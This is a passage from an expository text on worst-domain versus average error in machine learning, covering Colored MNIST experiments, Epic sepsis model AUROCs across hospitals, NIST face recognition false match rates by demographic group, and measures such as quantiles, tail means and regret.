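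To test the score, Hwang and colleagues needed data for which they could calculate the true worst-domain error. They extended Colored MNIST to 101 domains, in which the share of images with the "wrong" color rises from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. A rule that uses only color has an average error of 0.5, but its error is 1 in the domain where every image has the "wrong" color. A rule that uses only shape has an error of 0.25 in every domain.

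In one benchmark setup, color misleads between 10% and 20% of the time in five domains and 90% of the time in a sixth. The color rule's average error is 0.275, only slightly above the shape rule's 0.25. Under the new measure, the color rule scores $0.9 + 0.8/4 = 1.1$, compared with 0.25 for the shape rule. The measure separates the two rules clearly, though 1.1 is not a realistic estimate of the error, since no error can exceed 1.

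They used such setups to compare 14 training methods, with three runs in each of 12 setups. The new score identified the method with the lowest true worst-domain error in 25 of the 36 cases, and the average did so in nine. Choosing a method by the average increased the true worst-domain error by up to about 70 percentage points. Group DRO was the best method in most cases. It could succeed here, unlike in the original Colored MNIST, because the training data included domains where color usually misleads.

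The advantage was smaller on more realistic images. Hwang and colleagues created 64 domains from PACS by applying 15 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to images in each of its four styles, and did the same for VLCS. In the main comparison, the rank correlation with the true worst-domain error ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 for the new score and from 0.32 to 0.89 for the average.

The evidence for including the gap is mixed. On the colored digits, the largest error alone had a slightly higher rank correlation with the truth than the full score did (0.749 against 0.720). On colored photographs of cats and dogs, the gap alone did best. The full score was clearly better only on a third dataset, but that result gave it the highest average across the three.

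The gap can help when none of the observed domains contains a reversal. Hwang and colleagues describe three domains where color misleads 10%, 15% and 20% of the time. Color has a smaller largest error than shape (0.20 against 0.25), but its full score is $0.20 + 0.10/1 = 0.30$, so the full score favors shape. This protection disappears as more domains from the same narrow range are added. With four domains the two rules tie, and with twelve the color rule wins with a score of 0.21, although it would still fail totally in a domain where color always misleads.

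## Records of systems in use

In many of the benchmark experiments, researchers chose the domains so that a misleading feature would stop predicting the right answer in one of them. To find out whether systems in everyday use perform as unevenly, we need one system's error rates across many real sites or groups of people.

In an early study of this kind, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from some US hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on the outside X-rays. They could also identify the hospital system from the image almost every time, so they could use its pneumonia rate as a clue. *Toward universal representations of the living* links such drops in accuracy to traces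 of equipment brands and local protocols in the images. The pneumonia study covered only three hospital systems, so it could show that accuracy falls elsewhere, but not how low it gets at the worst of many hospitals.

### Sepsis prediction at ten hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

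The plain error rate is a poor measure of a model that flags sepsis, because most patients do not have it. In a University of Michigan study, 6.6% of hospital stays involved sepsis. At the study's cutoff, the model flagged a third of those stays and 17% of the others, so it was wrong about roughly 20% of all stays. A rule that never raised an alarm would have been wrong about only 6.6%.

Evaluators therefore usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Ignoring ties, one minus the AUROC is the model's error rate at ranking such pairs. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and total failure would be 0.

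*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers every published outside test of Epic's models that met its criteria. It includes three studies of the first sepsis model, with 11 results in total. Nine came from hospitals (labeled A to I here) in a single network, and two came from Michigan.

| Hospital | Patient encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
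|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| Michigan (2024 study) | 77,582 | 4.9% | 0.62 |
| Michigan (2021 study) | 38,455 | 6.6% | 0.63 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The average over the 11 results is 0.65. None of these hospitals reached the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites. At hospital A the model did barely better than chance, which is still far from total failure.

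Hospital A was the largest in the group, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC runs only from 0.54 to 0.55, so a small sample does not explain its low figure. Patel and colleagues estimate that 99.7% of the variation among the 11 results comes from real differences between the studies' settings rather than from sampling error.

Their method of averaging treats the hospitals as draws from a distribution, much as the theory of domain generalization does. The 95% confidence interval for the average, 0.61 to 0.70, describes only the uncertainty about the mean. Given the spread of the 11 results, the AUROC at another hospital of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. A hospital that used the narrower interval to predict the AUROC for its own patients would be too confident.

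Here the largest hospital had the worst result, unlike in the earlier example, where the tool failed at the small hospitals. Weighting the nine networked hospitals by encounters lowers their average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.63. Hospitals A and B, where the model was least able to identify patients with sepsis, had 41% of the network's encounters and, because sepsis was so common there, about 59% of its sepsis cases.

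The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's summary of the nine-hospital study, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. Hospital H is a partial exception because it had the third-lowest AUROC despite an ordinary sepsis rate.

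The lowest published AUROC for the first model is lower still, at 0.47, which is slightly worse than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests ranging from that figure to 0.83. Studies differ in how they define sepsis and in how they score a model that updates its prediction many times per patient, and these differences may explain part of this wider range.

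### When the worst result comes from a small sample

Two other Epic models show why the size of the worst sample matters. One predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, and the other predicts whether a discharged patient will return.

| Epic model | Results | Average AUROC | Range | Patients or encounters in the worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 11 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 233,875 |
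| Deterioration | 15 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 500 |
| Readmission | 7 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 467 |

The deterioration model's average is almost exactly the 0.80 that Epic reported, but one result, from 500 patients with COVID-19, is far lower (confidence interval 0.57 to 0.68). The worst readmission result comes from 467 patients who were receiving antibiotics outside the hospital (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.58).

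The lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be lower than its true value, because chance helps make it the lowest. In both cases, though, even the top of the interval is well below the model's average, so some real loss of accuracy is likely. The readmission study can't show whether the model was useless for these patients or merely weak. Both domains were also special types of patient, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy varies from hospital to hospital. The deterioration model's results at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system are better evidence of that. They range from 0.72 to 0.85, and each hospital had more than 10,000 patients.

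### A second version, adjusted at each site

In 2022 Epic released a new sepsis model that each health system can fine-tune, or adjust using records of its own past patients. Each site gets its own predictor, so one model no longer has to work everywhere. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model at four health systems after each had fine-tuned it. They compared the sites at the cutoff that caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analyzed.

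| Health system | Encounters | AUROC | Cutoff needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The simple average of the four AUROCs is 0.87, and the worst is 0.82. On the same patients, the first version's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model therefore raised the lowest AUROC and narrowed the gap between the best and worst sites from 0.19 to 0.10. Because every site fine-tuned the new model, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning and how much from the better design.

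Sampling error does not explain Michigan's last place, since its interval runs from 0.81 to 0.83. Its result is far from total failure and well above chance, but the model put 18% of patient pairs in the wrong order there, compared with 8% at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues found weaker results at the two systems that consisted only of a major referral hospital, where patients are sicker and sepsis more often begins after admission.

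A hospital's rank can depend on the measure. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but only the third-highest share of alarms that were correct, because sepsis was rare there. The cutoffs also differed, so a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alarm at Michigan but not at Emory. If all four systems had used Emory's cutoff of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at the other three.

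The last column of the table shows another way a site's figure can look too good. The model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60% at both sites to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Alarms may also have led doctors to order more of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. But sepsis rates did not rise after the switch to the new model, and all four systems had already been using the old model's alarms.

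The figures for the four domains are also averages. Emory's 0.90 combines six hospitals, so it could hide a poor result at one of them. The study covered nine hospitals, while 731 were using the new model in August 2025. By the earlier calculation, good results at four randomly chosen sites would not rule out failure at half of all sites, and these four were not chosen at random.

Fine-tuning also requires data that small hospitals lack. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* describes a hospital network in which two of the three sites had too few patients to meet the guidelines for adapting a model locally. The new version may therefore help least at the remote hospitals that theorists hoped a universal predictor would serve.

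### Face recognition by birthplace, age and sex

In face analysis, the domains with published error rates are groups of people. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The highest error rate among the three programs was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would have given a 50% error rate, so even the worst program did better than chance on its worst group.

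The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests a different task, deciding whether two photos show the same person. Developers submit algorithms that give each pair of photos a similarity score. A false match occurs when photos of two different people reach the cutoff score. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency sets each algorithm's cutoff to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. It then measures the rate separately for groups defined by region of birth, age and sex, always comparing two people from the same group.

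NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports false match rates for one face recognition algorithm at a single cutoff. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times higher. Even the Polish men's rate was above the nominal 1 in 33,000. The nominal rate presumably comes from a broader mix of pairs, including people of different sexes, ages and origins, who are easier to tell apart. An average that includes these easier pairs can be lower than the rate within every group that matters.

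Yet an error of 1 in 72 is only 1.4%, far below a threshold such as 30%. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the use. When a phone compares its owner's face with one other face, the algorithm is nearly always right. A search, however, compares one photo with everyone in a database, and each comparison is another chance for a false match. The table shows the effect for a small database of 100 other people from the same group as the person in the photo. It assumes that the comparisons are independent, which NIST says is not true of every search algorithm.

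| Group | False match rate for one pair | Chance of at least one false match among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6% |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 | 39% |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 | 75% |

An operator would normally use a stricter cutoff for searches, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism rather than predict a real system's errors. NIST also tests searches directly, using a database of about 350,000 people from four regions. It sets the cutoff so that 0.2% of searches for eastern European women who are not in the database produce a false match. For one algorithm, the false match rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a more recent presentation, reports a rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women with one algorithm.

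Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the database contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 eastern European women, and more people from a group means more chances for a false match. NIST's correction divides the rate by the number of people from the group, which lowers the ratio to about 60. For West African women, NIST highlights a rate 19 times that of eastern European women, but the correction raises this ratio to about 50 because the database contained only 10,675 West African women. The group with the most errors in one database may not be the group on which the algorithm performs worst, and a different database could have a different worst group.

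Small samples probably don't explain the search results, which come from photos of more than 650,000 people divided into only eight groups. The comparison by country, age and sex has 60 groups, so the most extreme rate could be partly due to chance. However, the result for older Nigerian women fits NIST's general finding that false matches are more common among women, the old, the very young, and people with African or Asian faces. That finding has exceptions, and gaps this large are not inevitable. For one algorithm in the search test, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women.

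Failures to match two photos of the same person vary much less between groups than false matches do. They depend heavily on photo quality, while false match rates differ widely between groups even with good photos. A single error rate that combined the two kinds of mistake would hide this difference. NIST advises operators to set the cutoff for the group with the most false matches. This limits that group's rate, but a stricter cutoff makes the system miss more true matches in every group.

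NIST tests prototypes in a laboratory, though with photos from real visa applications and border crossings. Records from actual use are less precise. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and US regulators later banned it from doing so for five years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the regulators noted more false positives in stores that mainly served Black and Asian communities. This matches the direction of NIST's results, but comparing the average store with the worst one would require an error rate for each store.

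### Uneven reliability in general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model answers many kinds of question, so one can treat each kind as a domain. A high score on a single try doesn't show how the errors are spread. Suppose two models take an exam of 1,000 easy questions, and each would on average answer 97% correctly on a single try. The first always fails the same 30 questions and always gets the rest right. The second fails each of 100 questions 30% of the time and always gets the other 900 right.

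Over five independent tries at the exam, the first model is right every time on 97% of the questions, and the second on only about 92%. The first model always gets the same few questions wrong, while the second gets many questions wrong some of the time.

A breakdown of errors by subject can also mislead, because it shows each subject's share of the errors, not its error rate. Suppose 75% of a model's wrong answers on an exam are to questions about images. If those questions make up half of the exam, their error rate is three times that of the other questions. If they make up 75% of it, the two rates are equal.

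Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures how reliably it answers that question. This is related to failure on a whole domain, such as a population of patients, but it is not the same, because a model can be unreliable on individual questions while its error on every broad subject stays low. An exam made up of questions that some model has already gotten wrong is likely to overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

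### Which sites publish results

A few published evaluations can prove that a model's accuracy varies between hospitals, but they are much weaker evidence about the share of hospitals where it performs badly. The bounds on that share assume that sites are drawn at random, whereas hospitals decide for themselves whether to test a model and publish the result. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health describes a survey in which 61% of US hospitals evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with more money that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them.

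This selection could bias the published average for sepsis in either direction. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, which would make the average too favorable. They also excluded conference abstracts and papers that gave no AUROC, which may contain more of the poor results. But the hospitals that publish are often large university hospitals with very sick patients, where both versions of the sepsis model did worse. If smaller hospitals have easier cases, the model could perform better there than the published average, though these hospitals may lack the data to fine-tune the new version. Even the smallest hospital in the nine-hospital study recorded about 34,000 encounters in two and a half years, so the study offers little direct evidence about small rural hospitals.

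One remedy is to agree on the sites before anyone knows the results. In a research competition for models that outline tumors in medical scans, the organizers ran 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* reports good results for most models at most institutions but weaker ones at several. The top-ranked model failed on some cases even at institutions that had supplied training data. This design prevents institutions from withholding bad results. However, five institutions ran only some of the models because of technical problems, and institutions that join a research competition are not a random sample.

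NIST's tests have a similar advantage, because the agency reports each algorithm's results for every group tested. But the choice of groups limits what the tests can show. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and for the search test it selected countries with little recent migration from other continents. Error rates could be higher for people from countries outside the test than for any group in it. A group's average can also hide differences among its members, like those among the chest X-ray subsets within data from a single source.

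## Choosing between the average, the maximum and the measures in between

A developer who knows a tool's error rate at every hospital still has to decide which summary of those rates to minimize. The average and the maximum are the obvious candidates, but there are useful measures between them, and minimizing each one can produce a different tool.

### Five measures

Eastwood and colleagues propose minimizing a quantile of the error over domains. The 80% quantile is the lowest level that the error does not exceed on at least 80% of domains. For a general share $\alpha$,

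$$q_\alpha(h) = \min\{t : \Pr_{D\sim P}[\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le t] \ge \alpha\}.$$

If the $\alpha$-quantile of error across domains is at most $\tau$, then at most a fraction $1-\alpha$ of domains have error above $\tau$. Bounding the quantile is therefore another way to state the earlier guarantee for almost every domain.

The tail mean is the average error over the worst share $\gamma$ of domains. Its name in finance is conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) gives the standard formula for losses on single examples. With domains in place of examples, it becomes

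$$T_\gamma(h) = \min_t\Big\{t + \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{D\sim P}\big[\max(\mathrm{err}_D(h)-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $t$ is the error at which the worst share begins. With $\gamma = 1$ the tail mean is the ordinary average, and as $\gamma$ approaches zero it approaches the maximum. The tail mean is always at least the $(1-\gamma)$-quantile, so keeping it at or below $\tau$ also limits the bad-domain share to $\gamma$. Unlike the quantile, the tail mean always rises when the worst domains get worse.

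Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, suggest a measure that allows for some domains being harder than others. The regret of a rule on a domain is its error minus the lowest error that any rule in $H$ can reach there. They minimize the largest regret:

$$\max_{D\in G}\Big[\mathrm{err}_D(h) - \min_{g\in H}\mathrm{err}_D(g)\Big].$$

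### Three rules at ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals have equal weight and a developer has to choose between three rules. For each hospital, the last row gives the lowest error that any rule in $H$ could reach there.

| | Hospitals 1–8 | Hospital 9 | Hospital 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rule C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Best attainable | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

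Each of the three rules is the best by at least one measure.

| Measure | A | B | C | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% quantile | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | A |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.185 | C |
| Largest regret | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | C |
| Mean of the worst two | 1 | 0.3 | 0.325 | B |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | B |

Rule A is wrong about every patient at two hospitals, but its 80% quantile is zero because that quantile does not depend on the worst 20% of domains. Which rule is best also depends on the chosen quantile. At 90%, A's quantile rises to 1 and C becomes the best rule. Above 90%, B is the best.

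The tail mean changes more gradually. C has a lower tail mean than B when the tail includes more than about the worst 23% of hospitals, and B has a lower one when it includes fewer. A is never the best by this measure.

C has the lowest regret because some error at hospital 10 is unavoidable. C's error of 0.5 there is only 0.2 above the lowest attainable error, while all of B's error of 0.3 at the other nine hospitals is avoidable.

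### When nobody knows the future mix

The average depends on how common each domain is, and those proportions can change after training. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, give an example of this problem for models that learn from data on many people's phones. The training data come mainly from expensive phones, and 70% of their owners are technical users such as software engineers, while 95% of the owners of other phones are not technical.

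Suppose one rule has an error of 0.05 for technical users and 0.25 for everyone else, while another has an error of 0.15 for both. The first rule has the lower average error on the training data, at 0.11, but its average on the other phones is 0.24.

Mohri and colleagues therefore look for a rule that does well on every possible mixture of the training domains. Let $\lambda_i$ be the future weight of domain $i$, with all the weights adding up to 1. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so

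$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathrm{err}_{D_i}(h) \;\le\; \max_i\,\mathrm{err}_{D_i}(h).$$

The average error over any mixture of domains is at most the worst-domain error, and the two are equal when the worst domain has all the weight. A developer who knows nothing about the mix therefore gets the best guarantee by minimizing the worst-domain error.

Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove that a rule's regret on a mixture of domains is at most its largest regret on any one of them. No single rule can do better on the mixture than using the best rule for each domain separately, so the regret on the mixture is at most the average of the domains' regrets, which is at most the largest of them.

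The mix of domains can usually change only within limits. Suppose no domain's weight can grow by more than a factor of $1/\gamma$. The average error is then highest when the worst domain gets as much weight as the limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to 1. These domains originally had a total weight of $\gamma$, so the result is the mean error over the worst share $\gamma$ of the original mix. Eastwood and colleagues prove a general version of this equivalence.

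With ten equal hospitals and $\gamma = 0.2$, no hospital can have more than half of the patients. Rule C's average is then at most $0.5\times 0.5 + 0.5\times 0.15 = 0.325$, slightly worse than B's 0.3. If no hospital's share can grow more than fourfold, from 10% to 40%, C's average is at most 0.29, which makes C the better choice. So a developer can base $\gamma$ on a forecast of how far the mix of patients might shift. Such a forecast is easier to discuss with a hospital network than an abstract attitude to risk.

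The argument covers only mixtures of the listed domains. In the colored-digit task, mixing a domain where color misleads 10% of the time with one where it misleads 20% of the time never produces a domain where it misleads 90% of the time. But a small departure from such mixtures can raise the error only slightly above the known maximum. If 5% of a new hospital's patients are of an unfamiliar kind and the rest are a mixture of known ones, the error there can exceed that maximum by at most 0.05.

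The other limit is that uncertainty about the mix does not by itself require the maximum. A developer who can assign probabilities to the possible mixes can work out each domain's expected weight and minimize the average error using those weights. But Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, follow the statistician Peter Walley in arguing that giving every possibility equal probability is itself a precise belief, which someone who knows nothing has no grounds to hold. The maximum is easiest to defend when a developer has no basis for any probabilities, or when the harm from a bad outcome would far exceed the benefit from a good one.

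### Conditions that favor the maximum

An average over hospitals means little to someone who only goes to one of them. Under rule A, every patient of hospital 9 gets a wrong diagnosis, and the perfect results at hospitals 1–8 don't help them. The same applies to people who use a service in only one language. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) lists areas where researchers have trained for the worst group, including healthcare, recommendation systems and language models that must handle changes of topic.

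The maximum also makes sense when success in one place can't make up for harm in another. A hospital network could use money saved at one site to make up for slow paperwork at another, but correctly diagnosing other people doesn't make up for missing a patient's cancer. Someone who holds this view may still want to know how many patients are affected, which the maximum does not show.

An opponent may also choose the domain. Suppose a filter misses 1% of spam in most languages and 40% in one rare language. Its average error stays low until spammers find out and switch to that language. Mohri and colleagues describe their method as a game of this kind, in which nature picks the weights to make the loss as large as possible. The protection again covers only the listed domains, so it doesn't help against an opponent who can invent a new kind of message.

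Finally, the maximum suits a tool whose future users may differ greatly from today's, as in the phone example. If there is a reliable limit on how much the mix of users can change, the tail mean is enough.

### Conditions that favor the average or a quantile

Suppose a mail company uses a program to read addresses at ten sorting centers. Workers correct every misread address by hand, at the same cost everywhere, and the company knows how much mail each center handles. The total cost of corrections then depends only on the average error. If the company had to choose one of the three rules to read addresses, C would be the cheapest, and choosing B to protect the worst center would mean 62% more corrections than choosing C.

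The average is the right target here because the weights are known and stable, every mistake costs the same, and one party pays for all of them. If any of these conditions fails, an average with adjusted weights may still work. For example, if corrections cost twice as much at one center, the company can double that center's weight.

The choice of measure hardly matters when one rule is the best on every domain, because that rule is optimal by all five measures. It also hardly matters when the domains are nearly alike, because any rule's average is then close to its maximum. Freni and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which all the training domains were identical, and their method for minimizing the maximum did about as well as ordinary training.

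A quantile is a good target when people can avoid using a tool in the domains where it fails. If each hospital tests the tool on its own patients first, hospitals 9 and 10 will quickly find that rule A is always wrong and reject it, while the other eight get a perfect tool. Without such a test, a low quantile gives patients at the worst hospitals no protection.

The quantile also relies on the training domains being a random sample, which they rarely are. To get such a sample, Eastwood and colleagues suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, collecting data from them, and then deploying the tool to all US hospitals.

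### Who should decide

These conditions concern how people will use a tool, which its developers may not know. Singh and colleagues argue that the choice of measure is a value judgment and should belong to the people who operate the tool, such as doctors. An engineer who trains a model before knowing where it will be used can only guess what its users would want.

They therefore trained a model that takes the desired caution as an extra input. The operator can set this input anywhere from the average to the maximum, with tail means in between. They decided against letting operators weight each domain, because such weights are hard to interpret and an operator might weight easy domains too heavily.

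In one experiment, Singh and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals, with domains defined by season and year. For every setting, they compared each model with one trained for exactly that setting. The largest gap in loss was 4.81 for a model trained only for the average, 0.66 for one trained only for the maximum, and 0.42 for the adjustable model. On these data, wrongly assuming that the operator wanted the average could increase the loss much more than wrongly assuming the maximum. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what operators want may be difficult.

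### One noisy domain can dominate the maximum

A common objection to the maximum is that one domain with unreliable labels can determine the choice of rule. An example that Mohri and colleagues use to argue for the maximum also illustrates this objection. Suppose all patients have identical records, but all of them are ill at hospital 1 and only half are ill at hospital 2. The tool gives a probability of illness, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer.

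| Rule | Probability of illness | Loss at hospital 1 | Loss at hospital 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest maximum | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Lowest average | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Lowest regret | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

Mohri and colleagues point out that the rule with the lowest average loss has a higher maximum loss than necessary, even with unlimited data. But no rule can have a loss below 0.69 at hospital 2, where each patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy. To keep its loss there at 0.69, the rule with the lowest maximum also gives each patient at hospital 1 a 50% chance of being ill, although all of them are ill.

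The usual reply to this objection is to use regret, which subtracts the unavoidable part of the loss. Freni and colleagues show that, when $H$ contains an ideal rule for each domain, changing the amount of noise in a domain does not change which rule has the lowest maximum regret. Agarwal and Zhang compare two estimates of an average in an example where one of two data sources is much noisier than the other. The estimate with the lowest maximum loss has a regret of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the other estimate.

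They also show that regret can lead to a worse choice. In the table below, rule 1 is perfect on domain 1 but always wrong on domain 2.

| | Error on domain 1 | Error on domain 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Rule 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Rule 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Rule 2 has the lowest regret, but most people would choose rule 3, which is only slightly worse on domain 1 and far better on domain 2. Because rule 1 is perfect on domain 1, both alternatives have their largest regret there, and a difference of 0.01 on that domain is enough to rank rule 2 ahead of rule 3.

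Regret is also hard to measure, because the developer has to know the lowest attainable error on every domain. And it may be the wrong measure of whether a tool helps patients. If every rule would get at least 30% of the diagnoses at hospital 10 wrong, rule B has zero regret there, but the hospital's patients may still be better off without the tool. The relaxed benchmark described earlier is a simpler remedy for bad records, despite its risk for unusual hospitals.

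### Good domains can get worse for nothing

The maximum depends only on the worst domain, so it does not distinguish between rules that differ only elsewhere. Suppose $H$ also contained a rule with an error of 0.3 at hospital 10 and 0.1 at the other nine. Its maximum would equal B's, although B makes three times as many mistakes at those nine hospitals. Mohri and colleagues write that minimizing the maximum makes other groups worse off only if that helps the worst one. The measure alone does not ensure this, because it ranks the two rules equally.

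Freni and colleagues found this problem in their own method, which modifies random forests. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and each leaf of a tree gives a number, such as a house price. They keep the trees but recalculate the numbers to minimize the largest error over the training domains. If a leaf contains no cases from the worst domain, many different numbers for that leaf give the same maximum error. Their algorithm therefore starts from the ordinary forest's numbers and tends to stay close to them where the maximum error doesn't determine the number.

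A more general solution is to choose the rule with the lowest average error among those whose maximum error is at most $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.3$, this gives the improved rule if it is available and B otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, it gives C. The developer still has to choose $\tau$, which Dwork and colleagues describe as a trade-off between a strict goal and the share of domains that can meet it.

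This deals with pointless losses, but a stronger form of the objection remains. Going from A to B lowers the error from 1 to 0.3 at two hospitals and raises it from 0 to 0.3 at eight. With 1,000 patients at each hospital, B makes 1,000 more mistakes in total. Minimizing the maximum would mean accepting those extra mistakes for even a tiny gain at the worst hospital. A tail mean or a threshold is a better choice for someone who finds that unreasonable.

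Reducing the largest error can raise the average only modestly. In a simulation with three domains, Freni and colleagues reduced the largest squared error by 33% compared with an ordinary forest, while the average rose by about 6%.

### The worst case is hard to estimate

An average over ten hospitals uses all the data, but the error at the worst hospital has to be estimated from that hospital's records alone. In the bound of Mohri and colleagues, the uncertainty about the maximum depends on the smallest sample. For a single fixed rule and ten hospitals with 2,000 records each, their formula gives a margin of about 0.04 at 95% confidence. If one hospital has only 50 records, the margin rises to 0.23, however many records the others have. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that a typical phone has only a few hundred examples, which makes the bound loose.

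Chance also exaggerates the worst measured error, as it did with the worst AUROC results. If a rule has a true error of 0.2 at all ten hospitals and the developer tests it on 100 patients at each, the highest measured error will be about 0.26 on average. Min-max training may then focus on a hospital whose measured error was high only by chance.

Mohri and colleagues recommend grouping similar phones into larger domains. This gives more reliable error rates, but each rate is then an average that can hide a failure inside the group.

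Another approach, from Eastwood and colleagues, uses the spread of the errors. Their algorithm fits a smooth curve to the errors on the training domains and minimizes a quantile of that curve, which can lie above the largest error observed. In the colored-digit task, the color rule has training errors of 0.10 and 0.20, and the shape rule has an error of 0.25 in both domains. With a bell curve, the estimated 95% quantile is 0.27 for the color rule and 0.25 for the shape rule, so the algorithm selects the shape rule even though its largest training error is higher. This choice depends heavily on the assumed curve, since two domains give very little information about the shape of a distribution.

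Eastwood and colleagues also tested their method on wildlife camera photographs, training on 243 cameras and testing on 48 new ones. The table gives the loss, which can be greater than 1, on the new cameras.

| Training method | Average | 90% quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO (min-max training) | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile training, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
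| Quantile training, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Min-max training had the highest maximum error of the four methods. It had greatly improved results for the worst group on Waterbirds, but the test groups in that dataset were the same as the training groups. Quantile training's advantage may come partly from its starting point, because Eastwood and colleagues applied it to a model that had already gone through pooled training.

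The second large test used molecules, split into 43,793 test domains that averaged fewer than four molecules each. Quantile training with $\alpha = 0.99$ cut the largest loss from 16.0 to 7.2, while the average rose only from 0.051 to 0.053. But with so few molecules per domain, the largest loss could come from a single molecule. The published quantiles for group DRO are identical to those for the wildlife cameras, apparently because of a copying error, so this test can't show how min-max training compares.

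Freni and colleagues had more success on new domains by minimizing the maximum. They predicted house values in California's 25 largest counties, treating each county as a domain. In each test they trained on 20 counties and measured the largest error over the other five. Their modified forest had a lower maximum than an ordinary forest in four of five regional splits and in 126 of 200 random ones. Group DRO with a neural network did worse than the ordinary forest in all five regional splits. Minimizing the maximum over known domains can therefore sometimes lower it over new ones, but the type of model can matter as much as what it is trained to minimize.

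### Answers with more than one label

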